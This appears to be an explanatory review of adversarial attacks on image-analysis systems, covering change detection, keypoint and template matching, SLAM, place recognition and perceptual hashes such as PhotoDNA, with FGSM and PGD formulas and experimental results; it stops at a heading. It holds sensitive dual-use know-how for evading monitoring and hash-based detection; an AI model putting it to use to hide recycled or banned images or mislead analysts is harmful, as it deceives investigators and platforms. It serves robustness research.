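# Can automated image matching, change detection and object recognition be made to fail with altered or synthetic images?

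## What do these systems compute, and how can an image mislead them?

Image analysis software takes one or more images and estimates whether two pictures show the same place, whether something has changed between two dates, or whether a certain object is present. Analysts rely on it in satellite monitoring, where there are too many new images for people to look at them all, and in open-source investigation, where people check claims about events against public photographs and video. Online platforms use it to recognise copies of known pictures. Most current image analysis software uses neural networks, which are programs whose behaviour comes from a large set of numerical parameters set by training on example images.

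Someone who alters an image in the right way, sometimes too slightly for a person to notice, can make a neural network return a wrong answer with high confidence. Researchers call the altered image an adversarial example. Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues (2025) call this an evasion attack in *Adversarial Machine Learning*, the current edition of a standard vocabulary published by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). The attacker changes the input and leaves the trained model as it is. They distinguish evasion from poisoning, in which the attacker corrupts the training data or the model beforehand. They trace the earliest known evasion attacks to work by Kearns and Li in 1988, followed by attacks on spam filters in 2004. Two groups independently found an effective method for attacking neural networks in 2013, and the first study on satellite images followed in 2018.

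### Three systems on one analyst's desk

An analyst who monitors a remote compound for new buildings receives a satellite image of it every month and first has to align it with the previous month's image. Image matching software returns pairs of corresponding points, such as the same roof corner in both images. Other versions return a single result indicating whether two images show the same thing, which the analyst needs when someone posts a photograph online and claims that it comes from the compound. A miss is a failure to match two images of the same place, and a false alarm is a match between images of different places. Matching has no labels in the ordinary sense, so the closest equivalent to a wrong label is a roof corner paired with the wrong roof corner. Enough such pairs will shift the whole alignment.

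Change detection software takes the aligned pair and returns a map of the pixels where something differs. Semantic change detection also returns the type of land cover before and after, such as "bare ground to building". Yu, Xu and Ghamisi (2026) measure three kinds of error separately in *On the Adversarial Robustness of Remote Sensing Semantic Change Detection*. A miss is a real change that disappears from the map, so the new building stays hidden. A false alarm is a change reported where nothing happened, and someone may spend an afternoon on it or pay for another image. A wrong label is a real change that the software finds but misdescribes, for example by recording the new building as a pond.

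Object recognition software needs only one image. The simplest kind, classification, returns one label and a score for the whole image. Object detection returns a box and a label for each object. It can fail by leaving a building without a box (a miss), drawing a box around a patch of shadow (a false alarm), or marking a warehouse as a greenhouse (a wrong label).

Analysts often run these tools in sequence. An error in the alignment then carries into the change map, and errors in the change map affect which parts of the image analysts re-examine. Each tool produces its output by computing numerical scores and comparing them with a threshold or with each other. An attacker has to change the scores enough to change the result of that comparison, which does not require a visible change to the image.

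### Three routes to a wrong answer

An attacker with access to the image file can perturb its pixels, changing the stored values by small computed amounts. The perturbation's budget, written ε (epsilon), is the most that any one value may change, as a fraction of the full range. An 8-bit image stores each value as a whole number from 0 to 255, so a budget of 2/255 lets each value change by at most 2. Vassilev and colleagues call the required access testing data control, the ability to alter an input before the deployed model processes it. For the satellite images of the compound, the attacker would have to reach the file somewhere between the operator's servers and the analyst's disk, which usually requires a break-in or an insider. An attacker who posts a photograph online already has this access because they made the file.

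The second route is a physical attack, which alters the scene before anyone photographs it. The attacker needs access to the site but not to any file. The pixel budget does not apply here, because the attacker cannot touch most of the image but can change a small part of it as strongly as paint or tarpaulin allows. *An Investigation of Visual Foundation Models Robustness* (Gupta and Passerone, 2025), a survey of how well general-purpose vision models withstand disturbance, describes printed patches and stickers as among the most common means. The NIST vocabulary gives two well-known cases: printed spectacle frames that misled face recognition, and black and white stickers that misled a classifier of road signs. Such a pattern must keep working at distances, at angles and in lighting that the attacker does not choose, and despite the camera's limits. Still, this is the route most readily open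 to the party under observation, because whoever runs the compound controls its roofs and yards.

Someone can supply a synthetic image, one that a generative model has produced in whole or in part, through a channel from which the analyst accepts pictures, such as social media or a source who sends files. This does not require a place in the delivery chain, presence at the site, or knowledge of the analyst's software. The recognition software may work perfectly, since the picture does show a building, but the assumption that the picture records a real place is wrong.

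These routes can overlap. A synthetic image can also carry a perturbation, and attackers often compute a printed patch's pattern with the same mathematics they use for pixel perturbations.

Crude methods are prominent among the real cases that Vassilev and colleagues have collected. In the second half of 2020, the identity service ID.me found more than 80,000 attempts to defeat its face checks, in which people wore masks, used deepfakes or held up images of somebody else. Researchers also went through 4,600 images that a commercial detector of fraudulent web pages had marked as uncertain, and identified 100 as adversarial. The attackers had cropped, masked or blurred these images, and none had used an optimised perturbation. This is some evidence about what attackers do in practice, but the sample would miss a perturbation that worked well, because the detector would have given a confident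 wrong answer instead of marking the image as uncertain.

### From gradient to perturbation

The computed attacks adapt the method used to train the network. The training procedure gives the network an image x and calculates the loss L(θ, x, y), where θ stands for the network's parameters and y is the right answer for x. The loss is small when the network's output agrees with y and large when it does not. The procedure then calculates how a slight change in each parameter would affect the loss, and adjusts the parameters to lower it.

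An attacker holds θ fixed and makes the same calculation for the pixels, which gives the gradient of the loss with respect to the image, written ∇ₓL. The gradient has one entry for every pixel value. An entry is positive if raising that value would raise the loss, and negative if raising it would lower the loss. One backward pass through the network gives all the entries, so the calculation takes little compute.

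Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, turned this into a single-step attack, the fast gradient sign method (FGSM):

x′ = x + ε · sgn(∇ₓL(θ, x, y))

The function sgn keeps only the sign of each entry, so every pixel value moves up or down by the full budget ε, in whichever direction raises the loss. This raises the loss as much as possible if the budget limits each value separately and the loss behaves like a straight line near the original image. Goodfellow and colleagues changed the answer of GoogLeNet, a leading image classifier of the time, with a budget of 0.007, which is about the smallest step that an 8-bit image can record on that network's input scale.

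The loss of a real network does not follow a straight line for long, so one large step can overshoot. Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes many small steps and recalculates the gradient after each. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, made it the standard test. In their notation, slightly simplified:

xₜ₊₁ = Π( xₜ + α · sgn(∇ₓL(θ, xₜ, y)) )

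Here xₜ is the image after t steps and α is the step size. The projection Π moves any value that differs from the original image by more than ε back to the edge of the budget. Implementations also keep every value within the valid range for an image. The attacker usually starts from a random point inside the budget and may repeat the run from several such points.

Yu and colleagues compared FGSM and PGD directly on change detection, using six models and four datasets. FGSM took one step of 2/255, and PGD took ten steps of 0.5/255 within the same total budget. Both attacks had access to the models' internals and to both images of each pair. The attack success rate is the share of a model's F-score on unaltered images that the attack removes. The F-score is higher when a model finds real changes, describes them correctly and doesn't report others. Averaged over the datasets, FGSM removed 47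 to 60% of the score, depending on the model, and PGD removed 85 to 90%. An iterative variant without PGD's random start did about as well as PGD, so the gain came from repeated steps.

Anyone who uses PGD as a test may reasonably worry that a better gradient-based attack would find far more damaging perturbations. To check this, Mądry and colleagues restarted PGD 100,000 times on each of several images from two standard collections of small pictures, MNIST (handwritten digits) and CIFAR-10 (objects in ten classes). The runs ended at different perturbations but very similar loss values. From this they conjecture that attacks using only gradients will not do much better than PGD, though they do not rule out isolated, much more damaging perturbations that gradient-based attacks fail to find.

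Both formulas describe an untargeted attack, in which the attacker accepts any wrong answer. In a targeted attack, the attacker wants a particular answer, such as "no change", so they replace y with that answer and step to lower the loss. (The NIST text describes PGD in general as minimising the loss, which fits only the targeted form.) The method needs an output whose distance from a desired result can serve as a loss with a usable gradient. Both class labels and change maps meet this condition.

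### Why noise is a poor guide

A change of two steps out of 255 can affect even software that copes with haze, compression and sensor noise every day. Goodfellow and colleagues explain why with a model simple enough to work out by hand.

Suppose that the analyst's building detector were linear. It multiplies each pixel value, on a scale from 0 to 1, by a fixed weight, adds up the results together with a constant, and reports a building if the total is above zero. A colour image of 256 by 256 pixels has three values per pixel, 196,608 in all. Let every weight have size 0.0005, some of them positive and some negative, and let the budget be 2/255, or about 0.0078. To lower the score, the attacker reduces each value that has a positive weight and raises each value that has a negative one. A single change moves the score by about four millionths. But all of the changes push the same way, and the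 total shift is the budget times the average weight size m times the number of values n:

ε · m · n = 2/255 × 0.0005 × 196,608 ≈ 0.77

Now let a coin toss decide the direction of each change and keep its size. The pushes up and down largely cancel. On average the score does not move at all, and the standard deviation of the shift grows only with the square root of n:

ε · m · √n = 2/255 × 0.0005 × 443 ≈ 0.0017

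An image with a score of 0.5, well above the threshold for a building, falls to −0.27 under the aligned perturbation, and the detector no longer reports a building. Random changes of the same size to every pixel would do the same only if their combined effect on the score were nearly 290 standard deviations from its average.

If all the weights are the same size, the aligned shift is √n times the noise shift, whatever that size is. The ratio is about 443 here and would be about 1,770 for an image of 1,024 by 1,024 pixels, so noise is an even worse substitute for an attack in images with more pixels. The aligned shift itself grows with the image only if the weights do not shrink, and a trained model with more inputs may well have smaller weights.

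The same arithmetic applies to trained models. Goodfellow and colleagues took a linear classifier that distinguished handwritten 3s from 7s with an error rate of 1.6% and raised the error to 99% with FGSM, which for a linear model produces the worst perturbation the budget allows. The budget was 0.25, far above 2/255, which they justify by arguing that the digits are nearly pure black and white and stay legible. They also trained a small neural network on images with random noise of up to the same size, but this gave almost no protection. Its error on FGSM examples was 86 or 90%, depending on the type of noise, compared with 89% for a network with ordinary training.

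The change detection experiments show the same gap with alterations too small for anyone to notice. PGD removed 85 to 90% of the F-score, while Gaussian noise removed 0.02 to 0.05% and shifting the images by up to one pixel removed 1.4 to 3.2%. The comparison somewhat overstates the models' robustness to noise, because Yu and colleagues gave the noise a standard deviation of 0.5/255, a quarter of what PGD could use at each pixel. A matched test would have been fairer, but it is very unlikely that it would have closed a gap of more than a thousandfold. A supplier who shows that a product tolerates noise has therefore given the analyst very little evidence about how it would withstand a deliberate attack.

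### What the attacker has to know

FGSM and PGD as written need the model's parameters. Vassilev and colleagues call an attack white-box when the attacker has full knowledge of the system, including its architecture and training data. They concede that this is a very strong assumption, but make it to test a system against the worst case. It may be less far-fetched for image analysis than it sounds, because researchers publish many models for anyone to download. An outsider who learns that the analyst runs one of them unmodified can download its parameters too.

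In a black-box attack, the attacker knows little or nothing about the model's internals and can at most send it images and read the answers. If the answers include scores, the attacker can estimate the gradient from how the scores change when the image is altered slightly. If the answers are only labels, the attacker can start from an image that already gets the wrong answer and follow the boundary between the two labels towards the original. Recent techniques typically need fewer than 1,000 queries, according to the NIST text. An outsider can send queries to a public image search service, but not to a program that only the analyst can use on their own machine.

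A transfer attack requires no interaction with the target model. The attacker computes a perturbation on a substitute model, to which they have white-box access, and hopes it also works on the target. Sources label these attacks differently. Gupta and Passerone call the attack gray-box when the attacker trains the substitute on the target's training data, while the NIST text discusses substitutes as one of the black-box methods. Reported "black-box" successes can therefore depend on quite different amounts of knowledge about the target.

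How well perturbations transfer between models varies widely. In early tests on handwritten digits, Goodfellow and colleagues found that two quite different models often misclassified the same adversarial image in the same way. When a simple linear classifier and a deeper network both erred, they chose the same wrong label 85% of the time. The NIST text also reports universal perturbations, single patterns that cause errors on most images and carry over between network designs. Perturbations transferred poorly in change detection, where Yu and colleagues tried every pairing of their six models. They found an average attack success rate of 4.4% when the perturbation came from another model, against 88% when it came from the model itself.

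The highest figure in that experiment, 27%, came from a pair of models with the same type of encoder, the part of a network that turns an image into a compact numerical description. The same pair gave 13% in the reverse direction. Gupta and Passerone describe researchers who used CLIP, a public model that links images with text, as the substitute. Their perturbations transferred to large vision-language models, which take an image and text and answer in text, and with additional queries had high success in producing chosen answers. CLIP often supplies the image encoder in models of this kind. Both results suggest that an attacker gains a good deal from knowing which public components a product contains, though neither isolates the cause. Yu and colleagues warn against reading their low average as evidence of black-box security, since they tested only direct transfer, without queries or any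 of the known methods for making perturbations transfer better.

### Why adversarial examples exist at all

Researchers do not agree on a full explanation. Goodfellow and colleagues argue that the effect shown in the worked example above accounts for most of the problem. Designers build networks largely from linear parts because these are easy to train. They argue that the networks therefore behave almost linearly around any given image and share the weakness of linear models. This would also explain transfer, because models trained for the same task end up with similar weights, so a change that misleads one tends to mislead another. The main evidence is that FGSM, which assumes linearity, works on so many networks.

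Sotoudeh and Thakur (2019), in *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks*, tested the assumption directly. Many networks consist of linear pieces joined at kinks, and their method finds every kink on the straight line between two images. If the linear account held strictly, an image and its FGSM version would lie on the same piece. In small networks for MNIST and CIFAR-10, the line between them crossed many pieces, and more than a line of equal length in a random direction. The gradient along the line also differed from the gradient at the original image by more than 250% on average, so the kinks were not negligible. Networks trained against attacks were more linear than ordinary ones, which fits poorly with the theory that excessive linearity makes networks vulnerable. Mądry and colleagues had already found effective perturbations that ran against the original gradient.

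So the strict version of the linear account is false, at least for the small networks in that test. Many tiny changes can still add up to a large one, because this depends only on the number of pixels and on the attacker's freedom to choose the sign of each change. The change detection figures are consistent with this, since a single step along the first gradient does more than half as much damage as ten corrected steps.

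*Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues, 2019) offers a different explanation, based on the data. It argues that images contain patterns that help predict the correct label but that people cannot see and small changes can erase or replace. It calls these patterns non-robust features. Training rewards a network only for correct labels, so the network learns to rely on them as well as on visible patterns. On this view, a perturbation that makes a network label a warehouse as a greenhouse adds patterns that really are correlated with greenhouses, and another network that has learned the same patterns will make the same error.

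*Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction* (2020), a philosophical study of the question, summarizes two experiments that support the claim. In the first, networks trained only on adversarial images went on to classify ordinary new images well, which is hard to explain if the perturbations are meaningless noise. In the second, networks trained on images without the non-robust features were harder to attack but less accurate on ordinary images. This implies that some of what makes a network accurate also makes it easy to mislead.

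This account has difficulties. *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird* (2021) reports that some non-robust features are entangled with the visible ones, so a pattern that looks like noise can belong to something a person would recognise. People also seem better at detecting such patterns than the theory suggests. *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction* notes that when experimenters asked people to guess which label a machine had given to an adversarial image, they did well above chance for most of the images. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023) rejects the account's conclusion, and the NIST text lists dependence on non-robust features only as a possible explanation.

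## Can the matching of points and templates between two images be defeated?

Software can align two images of the same compound in two main ways. It can search one image for a small piece of the other, called a template, or it can find distinctive points in both images and pair them. In laboratory tests, researchers have made point matching fail for both hand-designed methods and neural networks. The severity varies considerably and depends largely on whether the false matches are consistent with one another.

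### Correlating a template

To find a template, the software slides it across the second image and computes a score at every position. The usual score is normalised cross-correlation (NCC). For a template with pixel values t₁ to tₙ and a window of the same size with values w₁ to wₙ:

NCC = Σ (tᵢ − t̄)(wᵢ − w̄) / √( Σ (tᵢ − t̄)² · Σ (wᵢ − w̄)² )

Here t̄ and w̄ are the average values of the template and the window. Subtracting them removes differences in brightness, and the division removes differences in contrast. The score runs from −1 to 1. The software picks the position with the highest score, usually only if that score exceeds a threshold.

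If a template has four pixels, (1, 2, 3, 4), the window (11, 12, 13, 14) is ten levels brighter but still scores 1, because the values in both differ from their averages by −1.5, −0.5, 0.5 and 1.5. Changing the window's last value from 14 to 4 lowers its average to 10 and makes the differences 1, 2, 3 and −6. The score then falls to −10/√(5 × 50), or about −0.63.

A smaller change to every pixel lowers the score almost as much. Raising the first two values by 2 and lowering the last two by 2 gives (13, 14, 11, 12), which scores −0.6 and stays within a limit of 2/255 per pixel. This works because the window has so little contrast. A window with more contrast, (11, 21, 31, 41), also scores 1 before the attack but still scores above 0.99 after the same four changes.

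To reduce a true match's score to zero, an attacker generally needs changes about as large as the contrast within the window. A larger template does not make this easier, because each extra pixel also adds support for the true match. Imperceptible perturbations should therefore threaten template matching mainly over snow, water or bare ground, where contrast is low. Physical changes can be much larger. Tyres laid on a parked aircraft, for example, can change many pixel values by far more than the contrast of the original surface. Published attacks concentrate on point matching and neural networks, so this reasoning rests more on arithmetic than on experiments.

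### From keypoints to one transformation

Plain template matching works poorly when images differ in rotation or scale, so software that compares images from different viewpoints often uses local features instead. *LoMa* (Nordström, Edstedt and colleagues, 2026) describes the standard sequence. A detector finds keypoints, which are places such as roof corners that it should be able to find again in another image. A descriptor turns the surroundings of each keypoint into a list of numbers, and a matcher pairs the keypoints whose lists are most alike.

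The best-known hand-designed method, the scale-invariant feature transform (SIFT), describes each keypoint with 128 numbers. It divides a 16-by-16-sample patch around the keypoint into 16 cells and records how strongly brightness changes in each of eight directions within each cell. It measures these directions relative to the keypoint's dominant orientation, so a rotated image gives nearly the same numbers. SuperPoint, a learned method, uses a neural network to find and describe keypoints.

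Matching always produces some wrong pairs, so the software looks for a single geometric transformation that fits as many pairs as possible. For a flat scene this is a homography, which describes how a plane shifts, turns and tilts from one view to the next. Four pairs are enough to determine it. Random sample consensus (RANSAC) draws four pairs at random, computes the homography they imply and counts how many other pairs fit it to within a few pixels. It repeats this many times and keeps the homography that fits the most pairs.

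Suppose the matcher returns 100 correct pairs and 400 false ones, scattered at random over an image of 640 by 480 pixels. The chance that a false pair agrees with the correct homography to within 3 pixels is about 1 in 11,000, so RANSAC will almost certainly discard all 400. But if an attacker can produce 120 false pairs that all agree on some other homography, more pairs will fit that homography than the correct one, and RANSAC will discard the 100 correct pairs as errors.

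An attacker who only wants the software to miss a match can spoil correct pairs, without making the false pairs agree with each other. If 100 of 500 pairs are correct, about one in 650 random draws of four pairs contains only correct ones. If the attacker spoils all but 20 of the correct pairs and leaves the 400 false ones in place, that falls to about one in 260,000. Software that stops after a few thousand draws will then probably find no match.

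An alteration can therefore interfere with any of the steps. It can erase keypoints, create new ones, change their descriptions, or add lookalikes that the matcher will pair with the wrong points. To get a false match past the geometric test, the attacker must also control where the lookalikes appear.

### Early attacks on SIFT

SIFT was an early target because forensic and copy-detection systems used it to recognise known pictures long before neural networks became dominant. *Understanding the Security and Robustness of SIFT* (Do, Kijak and colleagues, 2010) describes how Hsu and colleagues had disrupted keypoint detection with changes designed specifically for SIFT. *Deluding Image Recognition in SIFT-based CBIR Systems* (2010) reports attacks that hid images from SIFT-based search by removing keypoints and forging new ones at the same time.

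Removing keypoints can arouse suspicion, as Caldelli, Amerini and Costanzo (2015) note in *SIFT Match Removal and Keypoint Preservation Through Dominant Orientation Shift*. Their method keeps the keypoints but shifts their dominant orientation, so SIFT describes the same corner with different numbers. *Enlarging hacker's toolbox* (2012) had already attacked orientation in image search.

All of these attacks produce misses. *A survey on Kornia* (2020), which presents an image-processing software library, demonstrates an attack that produces a false alarm. It starts with two photographs that do not match and a homography chosen in advance. Gradient descent then alters both photographs until they have keypoints with similar SIFT descriptors in positions that fit the homography. The resulting false matches survived RANSAC.

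That demonstration required full knowledge of the software and control over both images, and the changes were visible. A source has control over both images when it supplies the "before" and "after" pictures, but not when an analyst compares its picture with an image from their own archive.

### Patches against SuperPoint

Pao, Lai and Lin (2024), in *Adversarial Patch for 3D Local Feature Extractor*, tried both to force false matches and to prevent correct ones. They used 59 scenes from HPatches, a standard collection, each with a reference image and five images from other viewpoints, and digitally inserted two patches into each scene. They wanted the software to match points on the first patch in one view with points on the second patch in the other. They distorted the second patch in advance so that it would look the same from the new viewpoint as the first patch did from the original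 viewpoint.

The simplest pattern was a chessboard, whose many corners SuperPoint readily detects as keypoints. Others were made with gradient steps using SuperPoint's own parameters, some starting from a chessboard. Pao and colleagues counted how many keypoints on the first patch were matched to the wrong patch and how many to the right one. They also used RANSAC to compute a homography from all the matches and recorded the share of image corners that it placed within 3 pixels of the correct position.

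| Patch and size in pixels | Matched to wrong patch | Matched to right patch | Corners placed correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
| No patch | – | – | 51% |
| Chessboard, 64 | 60% | 14% | 50% |
| Chessboard, 128 | 64% | 16% | 39% |
| Gradient-computed, 128 | 71% | 20% | 48% |
| Computed from a chessboard, 128 | 83% | 18% | 33% |
| Chessboard, 256 | 71% | 28% | 13% |

The patches achieved both aims for individual points, but the images could often still be aligned correctly because most keypoints lay elsewhere in the scene. With the best 128-pixel patch, for example, about a fifth of all keypoints lay on the first patch. The mismatch rates are therefore less worrying for an analyst than they appear, unless the patches cover a large part of the image.

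The number of false matches does not fully explain the failures, however. With a different gradient-computed patch, at 256 pixels, the software matched 73% of the patch's keypoints to the wrong patch, yet still placed 51% of the corners correctly, the same as with no patch. That patch also contained slightly more of the scene's keypoints than the chessboard did, so the large chessboard is unlikely to have done its damage just by covering up the scene. Its regular corners may have produced false matches that agreed with one another more precisely, but Pao and colleagues did not test this.

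The attacker in these trials also knew the second viewpoint. From viewpoints the patches were not designed for, the 128-pixel chessboard's mismatch rate fell from 64% to 44%, and 42% of corners were placed correctly. A satellite's viewing angle is often predictable, which would help an attacker on the ground, but no one printed or photographed these patches.

### Losing track of a moving camera

Drones and robots match points continuously for simultaneous localisation and mapping (SLAM), which builds a map from successive images and works out the camera's position on it. In *Black-box Adversarial Attacks on CNN-based SLAM Algorithms*, Gkeka, Sun and colleagues (2025) attacked GCN-SLAM, which combines a learned feature detector with an established mapping program. They computed FGSM perturbations on an ordinary image classifier, without access to the detector's internals, and added them to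 indoor video from a standard collection. They then measured the share of frames in which the system could not estimate the camera's position.

With a perturbation budget of 0.05, or about 13/255, the system lost 76% of the frames in one sequence where it had previously lost none. In a second sequence, covering a whole room, it lost 39% at a budget of 0.10. In a third, where the camera moved around a cluttered desk, it lost none even at 0.30. At the smallest budget, 0.005, the attack on whole frames caused almost no additional losses in any sequence. The successful attacks therefore used perturbations many times larger than the 2/255 that was enough to ruin change detection.

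Gkeka and colleagues report no comparison with random noise of the same size. The perturbations came from a network built for another task, and substituting two other classifiers gave very similar results. They attribute the effect to spurious features that the perturbation creates in flat areas, at different positions in each frame. Strong random noise might do the same. The experiment shows that disturbances of this size can break a learned SLAM system, but it does not establish that an attacker gains anything by computing them instead of using random noise.

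Some of the results are also erratic. Perturbing only the regions containing recognised objects caused the loss of 92% of frames in one sequence at the smallest budget, but none at budgets ten and twenty times larger. At a budget of 0.05, the same attack raised the share of frames lost by DXSLAM, a second learned system, from 9% to 96% in the first sequence but lowered it from 52% to 16% in the room sequence. Chance evidently plays a large part in whether these systems keep track, so the 76% figure is better read as an example of what can happen than as a typical rate.

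### Stitching and stereo

Image stitching software joins overlapping pictures into a wider one by aligning the overlap. In *Towards Robust Image Stitching*, Jiang, Li and colleagues (2024) designed a version of PGD that directly increases the misalignment. It perturbs both pictures by up to 8/255 in three steps. Two existing models stitched noticeably worse under attack even after adversarial training (training on attacked images). On 1,106 pairs of video frames, one of these models fell from 40.4 to 31.8 on a quality score for stitched images. Jiang and colleagues also searched for a network design that resists the attack, and their model's score went from 47.7 to 48.0 under attack.

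The attack was meant to misalign the pictures, yet the score rose slightly, which suggests that it is not a very sensitive measure of alignment. The scores measure how the finished picture looks. They support the claim that the new model's output deteriorates less, but an analyst who needs to know whether two roofs line up would want the error in pixels. The attack also used only three steps, which is few for a robustness test.

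Stereo matching pairs almost every pixel in two images taken from slightly different positions and computes depth from the offsets. The same principle yields terrain heights from satellite images. In *Towards Adversarially Robust and Domain Generalizable Stereo Matching*, Cheng, Healey and Wu (2021) devised an attack that changes both pixels showing the same physical point by the same amount, so the images remain as consistent with each other as before, as if someone had painted the surface. They report that the attack defeated leading neural networks with limits of 0.03 and 0.06 on the size of the changes.

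Their defence replaces the learned features used for matching with the census transform, a hand-designed method that records only whether each neighbouring pixel is at least as bright as the central one. If an attacker can change each pixel by at most 0.03 on a scale of 0 to 1, they cannot reverse a comparison between two pixels that differ by more than 0.06, or about 15 levels out of 255. They can reverse comparisons in low-contrast areas, but a change applied equally to both images tends to reverse the same comparisons in both, so the images still match.

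Cheng and colleagues claim a significant gain in robustness with accuracy close to that of the best existing methods. The mechanism is convincing, but their test may overstate the gain. A comparison of two values has no usable gradient, so they attacked a smooth approximation instead. They made it so steep that its output is almost always close to 0 or 1, which leaves it nearly flat except where the two values are almost equal. A gradient-based attack therefore has very little gradient to follow. An attack that does not depend on gradients would be a better check.

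### Recognising a place

Place recognition software turns each whole image into one long descriptor and returns the location of the most similar reference image. Retrieval systems compare images in the same way. In *Targeted Mismatch Adversarial Attack*, Tolias and colleagues (2019) altered images so that a search returned results for something else. The attack worked on systems they partly knew, but they found it challenging to transfer it to completely unknown networks. *An alternative proof of the vulnerability of retrieval in high intrinsic dimensionality* (2020) attributes the general weakness to two causes: small changes to an image can move its descriptor a long way, and even a short move can change which reference images are nearest.

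In *Adversarial Attacks and Detection in Visual Place Recognition for Safer Robot Navigation*, Malone, Claxton and colleagues (2025) tested FGSM on 3,876 street images taken under an overcast sky. The reference images came from a sunny drive along the same route. They computed the perturbations on one network, MixVPR, and tried them on three others. They measured the share of images that the software located to within 3 metres.

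| Network | Original images | Attacked images |
|---|---|---|
| MixVPR (used to compute the attack) | 86.2% | 24.5% |
| SALAD | 84.8% | 67.9% |
| AP-GeM | 71.1% | 60.2% |
| NetVLAD | 68.0% | 45.6% |

The transferred attack was weaker than the direct one but still had a substantial effect. SALAD remained the most accurate of the three, but it failed on about twice as many images as before. Malone and colleagues used the true locations to compute the perturbations, to find the greatest effect, and they do not state the limit on the perturbations' size. In a larger set of experiments, they overwrote part of the descriptor itself. Random values did little harm, but values copied from a reference image's descriptor caused large errors. An attacker would need access to the software to do this, so those results are little evidence of what altered pictures can do.

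Open-source investigators often have the harder task of matching a photograph taken on the ground with a satellite image. Published attacks on software for this task are hard to find. *Defending from GeoLocalization through Adversarial Road Trips* (2026) addresses a related problem, using adversarial methods to protect photographs from software that infers where they were taken.

### Newer matchers, and the older ones

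Most of the attacks above predate the strongest current methods. Some newer matchers compare points across the whole image without using keypoints. Others, such as the Visual Geometry Grounded Transformer (VGGT), build a 3D scene directly from several pictures. Nordström and colleagues improved the older keypoint approach by training on much more varied data. Their model outscores a widely used combination of detector and matcher by 18.6 points on a new collection of 1,000 difficult image pairs, though the difficulty comes from natural causes, not computed perturbations.

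*Generating Multi-view Adversarial Examples for Visual Geometry Grounded Transformer* (2026) describes itself as the first systematic study of attacks on such three-dimensional models. Its method trains a generator that perturbs all views of a scene at once, consistently across views and without a separate optimisation for each scene. If this works as well as claimed, checking the views against one another would offer little protection. The paper calls the method a serious threat to real deployments, but that is a prediction, and independent confirmation will take time.

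Hand-designed features such as SIFT may be harder to disrupt than learned ones. *SIFT-Graph* (2025) argues that SIFT descriptions remain relatively stable under small perturbations that disrupt neural networks, as long as the keypoint stays close to its original position. When Pao and colleagues tried their patches on SIFT, the most effective one reduced the share of correctly placed corners from 59% to 55%, compared with a fall from 51% to 33% for SuperPoint.

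But they had tuned that patch on SuperPoint, so the comparison favours SIFT. The early attacks targeted the presence and orientation of the keypoints, which *SIFT-Graph* takes as given. Malone and colleagues also describe an attack by Ikram and colleagues (2022) on ORB-SLAM, which uses hand-designed features. A single highly textured patch, inserted digitally or placed in the scene, made the system falsely detect a return to a place it had already mapped, and this distorted the whole map. An attacker also needs no inside knowledge of SIFT or ORB, since their formulas are public and the same for every user.

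There is little evidence for preferring either kind. A fair test would compute the strongest possible attack against each method, using the same images, budget and geometric check, and measure the final alignment error. None of these studies ran such a test or used satellite images.

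## Can fingerprint matching and reverse image search be defeated?

An investigator often needs to know whether a picture posted today is really an old one, and online platforms need to recognise pictures they have already removed. Comparing each upload with millions of stored images point by point would take too long, so many systems instead compare perceptual hashes, short codes that are similar for similar-looking images. Researchers have defeated all the best-known hashes in the laboratory, usually with a copy of the hashing software to experiment on. Attacks without such a copy work less reliably, but simply mirroring or cropping a picture can hide it from some systems.

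### From picture to code

*Adversarial Detection Avoidance Attacks* (Jain, Creţu and de Montjoye, 2021) describes several common hashes. The easiest to follow is dHash, which converts the image to grey, shrinks it to nine columns and eight rows, and compares each pixel with its neighbour on the right. It records a 1 if the neighbour is brighter and a 0 otherwise. Eight comparisons in each of eight rows give a 64-bit hash.

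Suppose that one row of the shrunken image has these values:

10, 12, 15, 15, 14, 20, 22, 21, 25

The row's eight bits are 11001101. Brightening every value by the same amount doesn't change them. Raising the fourth value from 15 to 16 flips the third bit, because the third and fourth values were equal before. Mirroring the row gives 01001000, which differs from the original in three of the eight bits. Small changes therefore matter most where the two values being compared are nearly equal. A change like mirroring can flip more bits, even though any viewer would still recognize the image.

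The software compares two images by counting the bits that differ between their hashes. It reports a match if this number, called the distance, is at or below a threshold.

Other hashes record different features. The open-source pHash (64 bits) and Meta's PDQ (256 bits) capture the coarse pattern of light and dark across the whole image. Microsoft's PhotoDNA divides the image into a grid of 6 by 6 cells and records how brightness changes within each cell, giving 144 values. More than 70 companies use PhotoDNA, according to *Robustness of Practical Perceptual Hashing Algorithms to Hash-Evasion and Hash-Inversion Attacks* (2024). Apple's NeuralHash, released in 2021, uses a neural network to turn the image into 128 numbers, then reduces these to 96 bits.

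### Where to set the threshold

Suppose an investigator's archive holds a photograph of a damaged bridge and the photograph's 64-bit hash. Seven new images arrive, four of which are copies of the photograph. The recompressed copy's hash differs from the original's by 2 bits, the hash of a copy with a small logo by 5, the cropped copy's by 11 and the mirrored copy's by 27. The other three images show something else, and their hashes differ from the original's by 9, 24 and 31 bits.

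| Threshold | Copies found | Copies missed | False matches |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1 | 3 | 0 |
| 8 | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| 12 | 3 | 1 | 1 |
| 28 | 4 | 0 | 2 |

No threshold separates the two groups, because one unrelated image is closer to the bridge than the cropped copy is. A larger archive makes false matches more likely because the software compares each new image with every stored hash, and even a rare coincidence becomes likely after 100,000 comparisons.

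Jain and colleagues estimated how many false matches PDQ would produce with a database of that size and the 4.5 billion images that people shared on WhatsApp each day in 2017. A threshold of 70 bits would produce about 1 million a day, a threshold of 85 about 130 million, and a threshold of 90 about 1.6 billion, more than a third of all the images shared.

### Evasion, collision and leakage

In an evasion attack, someone alters a known image so that it no longer matches the hash stored for the original. If they repost last year's photograph of a bridge as today's, an investigator who searches for earlier copies finds none and may accept the photograph as new. Similarly, a platform that has removed a picture fails to recognise the altered version when someone uploads it.

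In a collision attack, someone alters an unrelated image so that it matches a stored hash. An investigator might then dismiss a genuine new photograph as a recycled one, or spend hours on false alarms. On a platform, a user who unknowingly forwards the altered image may come under suspicion.

Organisations share lists of hashes partly to avoid sharing the pictures, which may show victims or come from a protected source. If a hash leaks what its picture shows, it fails to keep the picture confidential, and the list is sensitive too.

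### Attacks on the established hashes

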